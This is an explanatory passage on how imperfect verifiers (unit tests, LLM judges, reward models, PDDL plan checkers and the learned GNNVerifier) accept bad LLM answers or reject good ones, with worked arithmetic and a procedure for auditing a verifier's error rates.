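Checking an answer repeatedly raises the precision ceiling only if it raises (1 − b)/a, the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct answers to the rate for wrong ones. Iyengar tested this with majority votes among calls to eight LLM judges. On mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so additional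 calls mostly repeated the same mistakes. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors were less alike, and nine calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

SPLIT counts a missing answer as a failure, just like a wrong one. This matters when the LLM has only one attempt. In a test on software repairs, an LLM verifier lowered the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1% by rejecting correct repairs, so SPLIT recommends against using the verifier in that case. A manager who would rather delay a delivery than strand a van should penalize wrong plans more than missing ones, as Stroebl and colleagues do.

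### Stronger LLMs make mistakes that are harder to catch

Iyengar also measured a directly, as the share of wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early LLM, to 31% for GPT-4o, and across 17 LLMs it correlated almost perfectly with programming ability. The pattern was the same on MBPP and on a set of competition problems. The share probably rises because stronger LLMs rarely make the crude mistakes that any test would catch, so a larger proportion of their mistakes are subtle.

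This is compatible with the finding that weaker LLMs' accepted programs are more often wrong, because Iyengar's figure is the share of wrong programs that pass, and Stroebl and colleagues' is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that Vicuna writes correct programs 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% of the time, and that the tests never reject a correct program. By the acceptance formula, 88% of Vicuna's accepted programs are correct, compared with 95% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's share is higher even though its wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass, because it writes far fewer of them.

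When a checker gives a score instead of a pass or fail, adjusting the passing score for each LLM can correct much of this effect. Iyengar compared a stronger and a weaker LLM using 19 reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers. With the same passing score for both LLMs, the stronger one's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker one's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When each LLM's passing score was set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened under only nine, which is what chance would give. This correction can't be used with unit tests or VAL, which have no passing score to adjust.

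### What carries over from code to plans

The same arithmetic applies to plan checking, because it holds for any checker that accepts some bad answers. Stroebl and colleagues list the travel critics used by Gundawar and colleagues among their examples of imperfect verifiers. The percentages, however, don't apply to plans, because tests and domain models fail in different ways.

A test suite tries a program on only a few inputs. A plan checker tests every step, so its false acceptances come from faults in the written description. Without such faults, a can be exactly zero, which a finite set of tests can rarely achieve. A plan checker can also reject good plans, whereas Stroebl and colleagues' data contain no false rejections, partly because they removed the tasks where the two sets of tests conflicted.

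In HumanEval and MBPP, each task has its own tests, so a poor test affects only one task. A domain model usually serves many tasks, and one missing line can affect all of them. If the rules omit the loss of charge, the checker may be right about every one-way trip and wrong about every round trip without a charging step. An average such as a = 0.10 would not show this pattern. But adding the missing line would fix all of these errors.

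Stronger LLMs plausibly also write bad plans that are harder to catch, though nobody seems to have measured this. An LLM whose plans always include unloading the box can still write one that fails because of something the rules omit, and VAL can't catch that. In the extreme case, VAL accepts nearly every bad plan (a is close to 1), so the manager learns almost nothing from acceptance, though few plans may fail because p is high.

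### Learned verifiers

Some checkers learn from examples instead of applying written rules. *GNNVerifier* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents one for plans that chain software tools together, such as downloading a video, extracting the sound and transcribing it. The checker represents each plan as a graph, with a node for each tool call and arrows showing which call feeds which. A graph neural network, which passes information along the arrows, then scores the whole plan and assigns a risk to each node and arrow.

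The researchers had correct plans for training but few labelled mistakes, so they used a program to corrupt each correct plan by swapping a tool for a similar one, deleting some steps, or merging several steps into one. The program kept only corrupted plans in which each tool's output still fitted the next tool's input, so a simple check of data types wouldn't have detected the errors. The network learned to give lower scores to more badly corrupted plans and to locate the errors.

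If a new plan scores below a threshold, an LLM may make up to three changes at the risky points, and the system keeps the revised plan only if it scores higher. The table shows the share of plans that exactly matched a reference answer, with GPT-4o as the planner and one round of revision. The rule check, adapted from the earlier system VeriPlan, tests only whether neighbouring tools are compatible.

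| Tools | No revision | LLM revises its own plan | Rule check | GNNVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| machine-learning models | 34.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 43.8% |
| multimedia | 49.6% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 58.6% |
| everyday services | 72.8% | 48.2% | 72.8% | 78.8% |
| UltraTool (a larger collection) | 36.8% | 30.8% | 42.4% | 42.8% |

GNNVerifier improved all four scores, although it barely beat the rule check on UltraTool. Replacing its graph network with one that ignores the arrows lowered accuracy on the machine-learning tasks to 33.0%, slightly below the accuracy of unrevised plans.

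These scores measure the whole process of checking and repair, and can't be used to work out a or b. The system also never withholds a plan. It returns the original if the revision doesn't score higher, so 21% to 57% of its final plans differed from the reference. Some of those may still have worked, because a task can have more than one good plan.

A learned verifier may catch errors that the rules miss. If every recorded round trip includes a charging step, the network may give Plan A a low score even though nobody wrote a rule about the battery. But its score isn't a proof, and a real LLM's mistakes may not resemble the artificial ones. Iyengar's results with reward models suggest that the threshold also needs resetting for each new LLM. A learned verifier is probably best used as a second filter after a rule-based checker, where it can lower a but adds some false rejections.

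### How strong the published evidence is

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues suggests that managers can't yet rely on published values of a and b instead of measuring them. They searched six databases in May 2026, included 38 studies, and rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a system from medical research. Its levels are High, Moderate, Low and Very Low, and a Very Low rating means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

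No claim was rated High, and seven were rated Very Low, including the PDDL translation scores, the success rates of runtime monitors and the "verifier tax". Most of these rest on a single study in a narrow setting. The two claims rated Moderate are that LLMs write grammatical temporal logic more than 90% of the time, and that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a 2024 safety benchmark. Newer agents may well do better.

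None of the nine claims is about how often accepted plans fail. The closest measurement is the 9% failure rate that Laule and colleagues found for plans based on one LLM's own rules, in a few simulated domains.

The ratings apply to measured figures, not to theorems. Abdulaziz and Lammich's proof that their checker is correct doesn't need replication, but it doesn't show how often accepted plans fail in practice. The review's 38 studies also don't include LLM-Modulo, and its criteria exclude relevant planning research that doesn't involve LLMs, such as the work on safe action models.

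The review also has weaknesses, which Dantas and colleagues report. One person selected the studies. In September 2026, three of the researchers tested the selection by repeating the search and screening the 37 titles and abstracts it returned. They mostly agreed, but found 11 relevant papers the review had missed, ten of them published before the original search. All three also judged three of the included studies to be off topic. Nobody repeated the full-text screening or the extraction of results.

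The ratings may also be too high. Dantas and colleagues start each claim at High and subtract a level for each weakness, whereas GRADE starts studies without random assignment at Low. They say that the stricter start would lower every rating by one level, but Low is two levels below High. The two claims rated Moderate lost one level and the other seven lost more, so all nine would be rated Very Low if they had started at Low.

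### How to audit a verifier

Someone who relies on a verifier therefore has to measure its errors on their own tasks.

1. Write down what counts as success before looking at any plan. For the van, this could include an undamaged box and a return before closing time, even if the PDDL goal mentions neither.
2. Take a random sample of the plans that the system accepted for real requests. Plans that people complained about are not a random sample.
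3. Carry out the sampled plans where that is safe. Otherwise, ask someone who knows the van and the clinic to review them without seeing the verdicts. A reviewer who works from the written rules will miss whatever the rules omit.
4. Sample rejected plans too, and have the same people judge whether they would have worked.
5. Add tasks that are known to be unsolvable, such as a round trip when the clinic's charger is broken, and report them separately.
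6. Break the results down by kind of task and by the number of attempts the LLM needed.
7. Repeat the audit when the LLM, the prompt, the rules or the kind of task changes.

Estimating a and b requires reviewing rejected plans as well as accepted ones. Suppose the LLM proposes 1,000 plans and the checker accepts 400. Reviewers examine 100 accepted plans and find ten bad ones, then examine 100 rejected plans and find five good ones. Scaling these results to all 1,000 plans gives 360 good and 40 bad accepted plans, and 30 good and 570 bad rejected plans. The estimates are a = 40/610, or about 7%, b = 30/390, or about 8%, and p = 39%.

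When a task is unsolvable, no plan is correct (p = 0), so every accepted plan is bad. If the verifier accepts 10% of bad plans (a = 10%) and the loop allows up to 15 independent attempts, it returns a bad plan for 79% of these tasks. An audit limited to solvable tasks would miss these errors.

The share of accepted plans that are bad can also rise without any change to the checker. With p = 0.95, a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, only about 0.6% of accepted plans are bad, and an audit might well find none. If the manager then uses the same system for harder deliveries, where p is 0.30, about 20% of accepted plans will be bad, even if a and b stay the same.

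### What zero failures in 300 plans shows

Suppose the auditors carry out 300 accepted plans and all of them work. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)³⁰⁰. For f = 1%, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

and for any higher failure rate it is smaller still. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. For n plans without a failure, the limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 plans. A single failure in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

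The calculation assumes that the auditors chose the plans at random from the same kinds of request that the system will receive later, fixed the sample size in advance, and kept the system unchanged throughout. The 95% figure no longer applies if they correct the rule after each failure and restart the count until they get a run with no failures.

Reviewers must also recognise every failure. If they notice only half, finding no failures in 300 plans limits the true failure rate to about 2%, instead of 1%.

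The assumption that plans fail independently is the most likely to be wrong, because one missing rule can make many plans fail. If the 300 plans fall into 30 groups of ten, and the plans in each group always succeed or fail together, the audit amounts to 30 tests and the limit is about 10%. Auditors can learn almost nothing about a battery that drains faster in the cold from 300 summer deliveries, so they should spread the sample across seasons, vehicles and clinics.
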